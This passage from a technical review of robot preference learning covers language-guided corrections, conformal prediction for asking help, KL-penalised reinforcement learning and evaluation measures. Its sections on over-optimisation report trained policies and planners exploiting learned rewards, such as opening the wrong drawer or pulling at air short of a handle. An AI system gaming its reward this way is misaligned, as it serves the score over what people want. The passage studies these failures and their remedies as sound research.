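QuickLAP's language model also sees the correction before it proposes a shift, and the correction then enters the update as well. Abi Nader and colleagues defend this by splitting the likelihood as follows:

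P(correction, remark | weights) = P(correction | weights) × P(remark | correction, weights)

This is the chain rule of probability, which always holds, so the language term can depend on the correction. They add that the attention mask changes only the prior, so the mask is not counted again in the likelihood. They also assume that the remark depends on the driver's weights only through the shift the driver means to convey.

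The equation is sound, but the language model doesn't supply its last factor, the probability of the *words* given the correction and the weights. For "AHH!", that probability should be the same whatever the weights are. QuickLAP instead prompts the model for how much the weights should change, which the model can estimate from the correction alone. The mask has a similar problem. The model receives the feature changes before choosing the mask, so the prior already reflects some of the evidence.

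QuickLAP limits the effect of counting the same clue twice by averaging the two suggested changes instead of adding them. If the correction alone would raise the weight by 0.5 and the model repeats 0.5, the average is still 0.5. But the robot's estimate would appear too certain. With a prior precision of 1 and a language variance of 1, the repeated clue would halve the variance of the weight from 1 to 0.5, even though it added no information. QuickLAP doesn't carry this variance forward, but a robot that used the variance to choose questions might stop asking too soon.

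The error could also go the other way, because the prompt describes the current weights as already updated for the correction. If the driver wants a total change of 2 and the correction accounts for 0.5, the model might propose only the remaining 1.5. The formula would then use 1.5 as the whole change and raise the weight too little.

One way to check for double counting would be to give the model the correction with an empty remark, since any shift it then proposed couldn't have come from the words. Hiding the correction from the model would prevent double counting, but the QuickLAP tests showed that this makes vague remarks much harder to interpret. CLIPS doesn't have this trade-off because its language model is given only a command and a sentence, not the human's moves.

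### Knowing when to ask for help

A robot can also use badly calibrated probabilities safely if it first measures how far off they tend to be. Ren and colleagues did this in 2023 with a system called KnowNo. In their example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists up to four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E for "an option not listed here". Each option's score is the model's probability for its letter, so sentence length doesn't affect the score.

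The program then uses *conformal prediction*, a method for choosing a set of options that contains the right one with a specified probability. With only nine practice cases, it would work like this:

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** Suppose the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. **Score the errors.** Each score is 1 minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90.
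3. **Find the cutoff.** To allow 20% errors, multiply 0.8 by the number of cases plus one, rounding up if necessary. This gives 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 0.70.
4. **Build the set.** For a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person means. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

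The method works because the new case is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old ones. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right option is in the set. This is true even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but with a worse model the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time with both PaLM-2L and the weaker GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

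The guarantee applies to the average over all requests, not to each kind of request. If two thirds of requests are easy and succeed 95% of the time, the average is still 80% when the other third succeed only 50% of the time. The guarantee based on nine practice cases is also an average over the possible sets of practice cases. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff, so that 99% of such sets would meet the target.

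It also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text describes the scene accurately and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed only 76% of tasks.

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the practice ones, for example when the robot moves to another household. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a more cautious version that still holds if the change stays within a set limit. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that changing the settings for running the language model can break the guarantee even if the tasks stay the same. Tasks with several steps are also difficult because each action affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo handles this by treating a whole sequence as one case and scoring it by its worst step. In a food-sorting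 test with a 75% target, it completed 74% of tasks but needed help in 92% of trials.

### Asking, acting or learning

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system samples ten motions from the robot's policy, predicts their outcomes and has a vision-language model describe them. The model then assigns probabilities to the descriptions and to "none of the above". If the conformal set contains one motion, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

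The vision-language model was overconfident when asked directly, so they had it consider what the person might mean:

P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction)

Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten motions lead to the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole. If it first considers that the person may be left-handed, it assigns some probability to "none of the above".

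With 80 practice cases and a target of 85%, this approach gave the best balance between including the right options and asking few questions. When the model reasoned step by step before stating its confidence, it often treated every instruction as ambiguous, and the robot asked a question almost every time. On ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a system without calibration, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials. The 40 test cases are also too few to distinguish a true rate of 85% from one of 80% or 90%.

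Other researchers calibrate on the outcome of the whole task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) runs complete attempts to set how uncertain a VLA must be before it asks for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a separate network to use changes in a VLA's token probabilities over time to recognise when the VLA needs help. In that paper, conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline.

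### Common and personal preferences

A language model's knowledge of what most people want gives a robot a useful prior, but misleads it about unusual people. Suppose a robot is deciding whether its user wants a cup far from the laptop (weight 2) or close to it (weight −2). The robot asks the user to choose between two paths whose distances from the laptop differ by one unit. This unusual user always picks the closer path.

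| Prior probability of the common preference | Answers needed before the robot favours the unusual one | Information gain of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.10 bits |
| 0.999 | 4 | 0.002 bits |

If 95% of people want the cup far away, a prior of 0.95 is calibrated, and a user who disagrees needs to give only one extra answer. With a prior of 0.999, that user needs to give three extra answers. The higher prior also reduces the information gain from asking about the cup almost to zero, so the robot will probably never ask.

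Even with a calibrated prior, all the errors can fall on the same group of people. Suppose one user in ten is left-handed, the language model's probabilities reflect this, and the allowed error is 15%. If each practice case counts only the hole for the speaker's dominant hand as correct, the robot can stay within the limit by always choosing the right-hand hole and never asking. It succeeds 90% of the time, and every failure affects a left-handed person. Yuan and colleagues reduce this risk by marking every plausible reading of an ambiguous instruction as correct and requiring the set to contain all of them. This works only if the people labeling the cases consider left-handed users.

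Calibrating separately for each person would solve this, but it takes too many examples. Labelling 400 single-step cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half. The alternative is to let a person's own answers quickly override the common preference, but FLEX can't always do this once it has merged a laptop and a waterproof phone into one feature.

### Reward models that adapt without retraining

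Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, developed a reward model that takes a few of a person's past choices as part of its input and predicts their next choice without retraining. They built it for choices between two written responses to the same prompt. They started from base models to avoid preferences that later training might have added.

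For each pair, the model produces a *Beta distribution*, a curve over all the possible probabilities that the person prefers A. Its average, μ, is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the scores of A and B, and τ measures how concentrated the curve is around μ. If A scores two points higher than B, μ is 0.88. The curve's standard deviation is then 0.14 when τ is 4 and 0.05 when τ is 40. The predicted probability that the person picks A is 0.88 in both cases, but it is much less uncertain when τ is 40.

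Training rewards the model for predicting the observed choices and penalises it for moving far from a flat curve. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal response to a single choice of A is a μ of 2/3, the value Bayes' rule gives if every probability was equally plausible beforehand. A weaker penalty has the same effect as counting that choice more than once. With a weight of 0.1, the ideal μ is 11/12, as if the person had chosen A ten times.

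To test calibration, Hong and colleagues reversed some of the example choices and checked whether the model's predictions reversed equally often. The average gap was 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. In a separate test with 32 examples, the penalty reduced the gap from 0.25 to 0.10, while a plain Bradley-Terry model that saw the same examples had a gap of 0.26. When all the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, the model followed them up to 89% of the time.

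A person with a waterproof phone needs a model that follows their examples even when they go against the usual preference. The mathematics would apply directly to robots, since it covers any choice between two options. The number of examples needed is a bigger obstacle. On a general test of text preferences, accuracy was 60.5% with one example, 67.6% with 8 and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary fixed reward model scored 70.2%. Someone who answers ten questions about coffee might therefore be better off with the fixed model, unless their tastes are unusual.

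The model also gives a separate curve for each pair instead of a shared set of preference weights, so a person couldn't inspect it to see how much the laptop matters, and the robot couldn't use Merker and colleagues' method to find which features are still unclear. The model would need training on comparisons of robot motion from people who disagree with one another.

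## How does reinforcement learning turn preferences into behaviour?

A robot with a better estimate of what a person wants must still act on it. The arm that Bajcsy and colleagues tested replans after each push, looking for the path that scores highest under the new weights, so the person sees the effect at once and the arm needs no training. But replanning requires a program that can predict how each path will change the features. This is feasible when the feature is distance from a laptop, but hard for tasks like folding shorts or scooping up toast.

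For tasks like those, robots increasingly use a learned policy, such as a VLA, that maps camera images directly to movements. The policy has no adjustable weight for distance from the laptop, so to change its behaviour, researchers either train it further or design it from the start to take the person's preferences as an extra input.

### The training loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning usually repeats four steps:

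1. The robot attempts the task many times with its current policy.
2. A person, or a pretrained model standing in for one, compares pairs of attempts.
3. A program trains a reward network on the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its attempts earn more of the learned reward.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry loss, as Christiano and colleagues did. In terms of the two scores, it is

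loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected attempt) − r(preferred attempt)))

In the fourth step, the program makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than usual, and less probable if they led to less.

The loop has to repeat because the reward network was trained only on attempts by earlier policies. As the policy changes, its attempts look less like them, and the network's scores become less reliable. If training continues anyway, the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called *over-optimisation*.

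### A penalty for leaving the original policy

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the original one:

objective = average reward − penalty strength × Σ new probability × log(new probability / original probability)

The sum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

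Suppose a robot has three ways to deliver the coffee, and the penalty strength is 1.

| Behaviour | Original probability | Reward | Original probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path over the laptop | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Slight detour | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Wide detour | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The last column is the best possible policy under this objective. To get it, we multiply each original probability by exp(reward / penalty strength), then divide by the total, 2.38, so that the results add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the formula by finding where the slope of the objective is zero. For every behaviour, this gives

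log(new probability / original probability) = reward / penalty strength + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The policy in the table is a good compromise because it scores higher than both the original policy and always taking the wide detour. Its average reward of 1.55 minus its penalty of 0.68 gives a score of 0.87. The original policy has an average reward of 0.40 and no penalty, so it scores 0.40. Always taking the wide detour earns a reward of 3 but has a penalty of 3.00, so it scores 0.

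The penalty strength sets how much training changes the policy. With a strength of 3, the probability of the wide detour rises only from 0.05 to 0.11, while with a strength of 0.5 it rises to 0.89.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), a paper on language models, treats the original policy as the prior and exp(reward / penalty strength) as the evidence. A real training program only approximates this solution, because a robot has far more than three possible behaviours and the program can try only some of them.

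### Failures that grow along with success

In the table, the slight detour became more common although it wasn't the best option. Its reward of 1 was above the original average of 0.40, which is enough when the penalty is strong. A failure can become more common in the same way if the reward network scores it above average.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this with Robometer, the general-purpose reward model from Liang and colleagues. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It started with a *diffusion policy*, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Before the extra training, it opened the correct drawer 17% of the time and the wrong one 14%. Most of its other attempts achieved little. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training on different rewards.

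| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The success rate made training with Robometer look more effective than it was, and Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. It scored a success above a failure about 85% of the time, but mostly because so many of the failures were obvious. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

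On average, Robometer gave successes a score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes scored well above average, so the formula predicts that both will become more common. As a rough check, suppose every attempt gets the average score of its group and the penalty strength is 0.5, a value chosen to fit the results. The formula then predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. Training produced about 27% and 25%.

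Luo and colleagues found that a stronger penalty only slows the growth of these failures. They suggest instead running the original policy before training, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube. The researchers predicted beforehand that Robometer would cause trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it from 18% to zero in the other two. Across both tasks, the check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before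 training.

The last row of the table shows their repair. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer, so the robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. When the researchers moved the policies to a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training with plain Robometer, 10.8% after training with the repair and 8.3% for the original policy.

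The repair needs a simulator during training and would not suit some preferences. For example, if the robot knocks a laptop off the table while delivering coffee, putting the laptop back before scoring would hide the damage.

### Planners can exploit a learned reward too

Replanning avoids retraining, but a planner that searches for the highest learned reward can also exploit errors in that reward. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested this in simulation with a planner that starts from a policy copied from demonstrations. At every step, the planner draws 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them with a learned reward, and executes the first action of their weighted average. The weights are proportional to exp(score / temperature), which is the same formula as before, with the temperature as the penalty strength and the 256 variations in place of the original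 policy.

In one task, an arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips, and the reward network trained on those answers predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly. The copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs without any search. With a high temperature, which keeps the search gentle, the planner opened it in all 20 runs. With a low temperature, which makes it search hard, the planner never opened the drawer, and in a recorded run the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Searching hard with the true reward beat the copied policy, so the hard search alone didn't cause the failure.

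The trouble seems to come from pairs that are too similar to judge easily. The researcher could not choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. When a program that knew the true reward ordered all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When the program ordered only the pairs the researcher had decided, hard search never opened the drawer. A planner comparing 256 similar plans depends on small differences that people find hard to see.

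Bakshi and Bose also derive how much improvement a planner can guarantee:

guaranteed gain = apparent gain − spread of the scoring errors × distance moved

If the planner gives equal weight to the best k of N plans, the distance moved is √(N/k − 1). Suppose the 256 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The single best plan scores about 2.8 above average, but the distance is 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16, or −5.2. The best 64 plans score only 1.27 above average, but the distance is 1.73 and the guaranteed gain is +0.4. This is a worst case, and real errors usually do less harm, but it shows why taking the top-scoring plan is risky and why drawing more plans can make it riskier.

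The researchers compared several safeguards:

- **Caution.** The program trains five reward networks and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. With 500 comparisons labelled by a program, this raised hard search from 11 successes in 20 runs to 10 in 10. With the human labels it succeeded once in 10 runs, probably because networks trained on the same answers share the same mistakes.
- **Calibration.** Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposed plans, and the program searches only as hard as the reward network's agreement with those rankings justifies. With rankings from the true reward, the drawer opened in all 50 runs. For the network trained on human labels, though, the program declined to search at all, which is safe but improves nothing.
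- **New labels.** Half of the 500 comparisons come from the planner's own attempts. Combined with the cautious networks, this opened the drawer in all 10 runs and earned more true reward than the copied policy.

A real robot would need a person to rank the plans for calibration, and who does the ranking matters. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the researcher who had labelled the training pairs ranked the plans, and in all 10 when the other researcher did. A person checking a reward trained on their own answers can't detect a bias they share with it. Correcting for the many ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10, but only two people took part, so the pattern needs testing with more people.

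*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward wherever annotators disagree. That might not have helped with the drawer, since the two researchers agreed on all 73 pairs for which both stated a preference. During training, it may even help for a robot to seek out uncertainty. The planner in *UBP2* (2026) favours trajectories with a high predicted reward and high uncertainty, so that annotators can label the trajectories from which the reward network can learn most.

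### Reaching behaviour the policy never shows

The penalised solution also cannot introduce new behaviours. It multiplies the original probabilities, so a behaviour with an original probability of zero stays at zero, however much the person would like it. Very rare behaviours usually stay rare. If the robot in the coffee example also had a one-in-a-million chance of taking a fourth path with a reward of 3, that chance would rise to only about 1 in 120,000. A person watching a few dozen attempts would almost certainly never see that path, so they could not say they preferred it.

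Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, try to get around this in small steps. Their method steers a pretrained policy towards behaviour that it rarely or never produces, without new demonstrations or a learned reward. Each round works like this:

1. The robot makes 30 to 50 attempts with its current policy.
2. The attempts are ranked, and the top 40% of the successful ones go into a preferred set.
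3. The program trains the policy in two modes. A marker in the instruction switches on the preferred mode, which learns from the preferred set. The plain mode learns from all successful attempts so far.
4. When the robot acts, the program exaggerates the difference between the modes:

guided output = plain output + 5 × (preferred output − plain output)

If the plain mode would raise the cup at 1.0 centimetres per second and the preferred mode at 1.2, the guided output is 1.0 + 5 × 0.2, or 2.0, which is faster than either. In practice, the program applies the formula to the intermediate steps from which the policy builds a movement. The new attempts become the starting point for the next round, so the person can prefer behaviour that didn't exist before.

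In the researchers' mathematical analysis, each round still multiplies the current probabilities, so a movement with zero probability would stay at zero. In practice, the method gets past this limit because a neural network generalises from its examples and produces movements slightly outside them. The analysis doesn't guarantee that those movements will work.

π₀.₅, a successor to the π₀ model, controlled a real arm that put a cube on a plate. After 150 labelled attempts, its average time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. In a separate test, another 150 labelled attempts raised the cube's greatest height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. In a third test, the robot learned to throw the cube 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

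The results in simulation were more mixed. Speed rose by about 25% to 38% in ten rounds, and the greatest height of a bowl rose by 65% in eight rounds, but the strongest steering reduced success by 20% to 30%. In tests with a smaller policy, PrefPI changed behaviour more than the alternatives on two of three tasks. On the third, a method that learned an explicit reward and then used reinforcement learning changed it more and succeeded more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%.

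The original policy in that third task did almost the same thing every time, so there was little variation to rank. Rho and colleagues tested this explanation by training two policies on demonstrations with the same average carrying height but different ranges. When the heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres, PrefPI reached about 24 centimetres with over 85% success. When they ranged from 14 to 16, it reached about 20 centimetres with roughly 50% success.

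In the simulated tests with π₀.₅, the preferences came from a program that ranked the attempts by a computed score, such as the greatest height of the bowl. The paper doesn't specify who or what ranked the real arm's attempts, though time, height and distance are all easy to measure. The experiments show how far a consistent ranking can move a policy, but they don't test the method on someone who changes their mind or can't quite say why one attempt looks better.

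### Learning from interventions without a reward

Comparisons can also train a policy without a separate reward network. If we turn the penalised solution round, it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

reward = penalty strength × log(new probability / original probability) + constant

In the coffee example, the logarithm is 2.13 for the wide detour, whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.42, and −0.87 for the direct path, whose probability fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The difference between them, 3.0, equals the difference in reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from language-model training, puts these logarithms into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of reward scores. The policy then learns directly from the comparisons, and the original policy still acts as an anchor.

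Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a preferred and a rejected option for the same situation. A language model can write two answers to one question, but a robot that has dropped a cup can't go back and try a different movement. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels single actions. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The program marks the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and all other actions, the robot's and the person's, as desirable.

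For each action, the program computes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original one. Training then maximises

value = weight × σ(log ratio − average shift) for desirable actions

value = weight × σ(average shift − log ratio) for undesirable ones

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The average shift is the KL divergence from the original policy. A desirable action therefore has to gain more than the policy has moved in general, and an undesirable one has to gain less.

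When a VLA outputs movements as tokens, the token probabilities don't show how far a movement is from the right one, so a small error and a large one can look equally wrong. To set the weights, the program therefore converts the tokens back into movements and measures the distance. It gives more weight to desirable actions that the policy is still far from reproducing, and to undesirable ones that it is still close to repeating.

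The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks, with 50 trajectories per task that included human takeovers.

| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 40.5% |
| Copying demonstrations and corrections | 39.0% |
| DPO with artificial bad actions | 37.0% |
| Desirable and undesirable labels, without the distance weights | 43.5% |
| Full method | 48.0% |

Most of the full method's lead over the version without distance weights came from one task, making coffee. On a real robot arm that had to fit a square piece over a peg, the success rate rose from 65% to 85% (13 to 17 of 20 trials). In trials where the researchers moved the peg, the rate rose from 25% to 55%.

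The rule about ten actions is crude. The researchers demonstrated the real task at 20 actions per second, so ten actions last half a second. If a person takes a second to react, the program marks the mistake as desirable. The method also treats every takeover as a sign of failure. The same scheme would apply to someone who takes over because they don't like the cup near their laptop, but the researchers only measured whether the robot completed its task.

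### Gestures shaped by an audience

Some behaviour can be judged only by what people think of it. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write code for gestures to accompany 50 phrases spoken by Pepper, a humanoid robot, such as greetings and apologies. In each of five rounds, 50 new people watched videos of the gestures online and rated them from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity.

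After every round but the last, the researchers used the ratings to fine-tune the model with DPO on pairs of gestures, and added the ratings and a summary of people's comments to its prompt. By the fifth round, ratings were significantly higher on all three measures and for every type of phrase (p < 0.001). For example, the relevance rating for gestures that went with encouragement rose from 2.00 to 2.78. However, only about half of the final ratings were above 3.

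The ratings rose most in the second round, then fell somewhat before recovering. When the researchers tested the two kinds of feedback separately, the comments in the prompt helped most overall, while DPO mainly helped with relevance and fluidity.

The gestures also became less varied. After comments that criticised the arm movements, the model almost stopped using the arms. When the researchers removed the feedback from the prompt, the final model used the same four or five gestures for everything. One reason to expect this is that, under the penalised formula, a weak penalty puts most of the probability on whatever scores highest, as when the wide detour reached 0.89. A good gesture loses its appeal when the robot makes it every time, but people who rate short videos one by one may never notice the repetition.

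### Separate scores for separate qualities

All of these training methods reduce each attempt to a single overall judgement. Suppose a robot serves toast with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and in another uses a spatula but drops the toast. People may struggle to say which attempt is better overall, and two people may disagree for good reasons.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities they care about and compare the attempts on each one. Someone might prefer the first attempt for "quality of plating" and the second for "hygiene". A vision-language model then learns to score a video for any named quality. Its loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry losses for the separate answers:

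loss = Σ over qualities of log(1 + exp(r(worse attempt, quality) − r(better attempt, quality)))

Because the quality is part of the text input, the network can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

The researchers train a *reward-conditioned policy* rather than one that maximises a weighted sum of these scores, because they consider standard trial-and-error methods too slow for real robots. The program writes each recorded attempt's scores into the instruction, for example "put the toast in the plate, speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1", and trains π₀.₅ to reproduce that attempt when given that instruction. Bad attempts are useful too, because the policy learns from them which behaviour earns low scores. When the robot is in use, someone asks for high scores and can later ask for a different mixture without retraining the policy.

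The paper reports an average improvement of 38 percentage points over earlier methods across four real tasks, with 20 trials per method on each task.

| Task | Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | One overall preference, similar number of answers | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
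| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The 38-point lead is over copying, and the lead over the best single-preference method is 41 points. The bowl task favours the new method because the policies it was compared with couldn't be told which of the three bowls to use. Without that task, the lead over copying is still large, at 33 points. The average excludes the two simulated tasks mentioned in the abstract. In one of them, rearranging objects, the success rate was 84% with freeform preferences and 79% with single preferences, a difference well within the margin of error.

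"Freeform" also overstates how free the annotators were. The researchers set the qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks. Annotators wrote their own only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because annotators gave several answers after watching the videos once.

Separate scores also let the policy combine qualities that no demonstration had combined. In the other simulated task, the demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left-hand peg, but only slow ones on the right-hand peg. When asked for both high speed and the right-hand peg, the policy took about a third less time than one trained on overall preferences. Separate scores are therefore another way to get past the limit at zero, provided that each quality appears separately in the training data.

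A user still has to choose the target scores, and the set of qualities is fixed once the policy is trained. Torne and colleagues leave automatic selection of the scores to future work.

### Turning remarks into settings

A language model could choose such settings from what a person says. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built a system that does this for a mobile robot. Its policy takes four extra inputs between 0 and 1, which set the importance of a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. During training, the reward is a sum weighted by these numbers, so a single policy learns to behave sensibly under many combinations of weights. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions always count, whatever the person says.

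The system gets from a remark to the four numbers in three steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is present.
2. A language model turns the remark into a written rule for that kind of scene, such as keeping farther from people in the kitchen. It can also change or delete earlier rules.
3. Another language model call reads the scene and the rules and sets the four numbers.

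Changing the numbers changes the behaviour at once, as replanning does, but the robot doesn't have to search for a path. People can also read and edit the rules. But the robot can adjust only those four things. No number represents "Don't roll over the rug", just as no feature in QuickLAP represented the preference for the right-hand lane.

The researchers compared the numbers with hand-written answers for 27 indoor scenes. Of the four language models, all now old, Mistral Large 2.1 did best, with an average error of 0.10, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, with 0.44.

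In one study, 24 participants looked at pictures of rooms and described how they would want a robot to move there. Two language models turned these descriptions into written rules and explanations, which the participants rated on seven-point scales. For ease of interpretation, the rules from Mistral Large 2.1 scored 6.35 and those from GPT-4o scored 6.08. Participants liked the rules and explanations, but the robot never acted on their preferences, so the study doesn't show whether they would have liked the resulting behaviour.

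The researchers tested the behaviour separately, with five runs per setting in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. When the instruction was to keep away from people, the average distance rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen. The robot also slowed down in the kitchen, from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, although the instruction was only about distance, and the researchers don't explain why.

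On the real robot, describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules 5.9 and setting the numbers 3.3. The policy keeps driving the robot in the meantime, but if the steps run one after another, a new remark takes about 19 seconds to have any effect. At its normal kitchen speed, the robot would cover about 4.5 metres in that time, which is more than the entire 3.3-metre route.

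## How are these robots tested with people?

Sethuraman and colleagues asked 24 people how they wanted a robot to move around a room, but did not then have a robot move that way for them. Most studies in this field have a similar gap, because it is hard to combine a real robot, an ordinary user and a measurable right answer in one experiment.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run uses a program in place of a person. The researchers choose the preference weights, the program answers questions or makes corrections based on them, and the researchers check what the robot learns. They can repeat this thousands of times. The results show whether a method works for people who behave as the program does.

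People can also judge recorded behaviour, as 100 online raters did for CLIPS and 50 new viewers did in each round of the gesture study. These tests can use large samples, and they show how people interpret what a robot does. But viewers don't have to deal with the robot's mistakes or questions themselves.

In a third kind of test, people teach the robot themselves, which shows how they really steer, speak and answer. The robot is often simulated, partly for safety. Merker and colleagues point out that with a safety filter on a real arm, participants would see only acceptable behaviour and could never reject a dangerous path.

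Finally, people can live or work with a physical robot. Only this can show whether they still like its behaviour after a month.

### What the measures capture

*Weight error* is the gap between the learned preference weights and the true ones. For QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues rescale both sets of weights to a length of 1, then average the squared differences.

This error can shrink a lot without changing what the robot does. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.6 for keeping the cup upright. A detour scores one unit higher than the direct path on laptop distance and one unit lower on keeping the cup upright, so the detour is better by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2.

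| Learned weights (laptop, upright) | Weight error | Path the robot takes | Normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.40 | Direct | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 0.04 | Direct | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.20 | Detour | 1 |

The error is 90% lower in the second row than in the first, but the robot still takes the wrong path. In the third row, the error is five times higher than in the second, yet the robot takes the right path. The QuickLAP paper isn't clear about whether its main user study measured the error or the behaviour. It refers to the weight error from the simulations, but also describes the result as a comparison of the car's behaviour with the best behaviour.

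Normalized reward measures the behaviour itself, but the score depends on how bad the worst option is. If the best path earns 10, the robot's path 8 and the worst path 0, the robot scores 0.8. If the options also include a path that earns −90, the same behaviour scores 0.98. This makes it risky to compare scores between studies.

A high score also doesn't prove that the robot learned the preference. In one set of simulations by Merker and colleagues, the demonstrators ignored the cup's height above the table, yet the normalized reward was high from the start. Paths that did well on the other three features probably happened to do well on height too.

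Task success records only whether the robot finished the job. Rating scales, workload questionnaires and rankings record the person's experience, which doesn't always match how well the robot learned. When Merker and colleagues had people guide a real arm, naming the feature the robot was uncertain about was the only approach that improved the robot's reward, but only five of the 12 participants preferred it. Another five preferred to watch the robot's current path first, often because it gave them something concrete to correct, and two preferred to demonstrate without any guidance. Average workload was similar for all three approaches, between 25.6 and 28.3 out of 100, probably because people moved the same arm through the same motion each time.

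### Whose preference is it?

The table compares the main studies in which people taught a robot or described what they wanted from one. CLIPR is the interview system that writes a list of rules. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) studied people customising a small home robot called Kuri.

| Study | Participants | Robot | Who chose the preference |
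|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and colleagues, pushes | 10 with technical backgrounds | Physical arm | Experimenters |
| Merker and colleagues, explained demonstrations | 12 with moderate experience of robots | Physical arm | Experimenters |
| Merker and colleagues, explained questions | 12, average age 24 | Simulated arm | Experimenters |
| Abi Nader and colleagues, QuickLAP pilot | 12 experts | Simulated arm | Experimenters |
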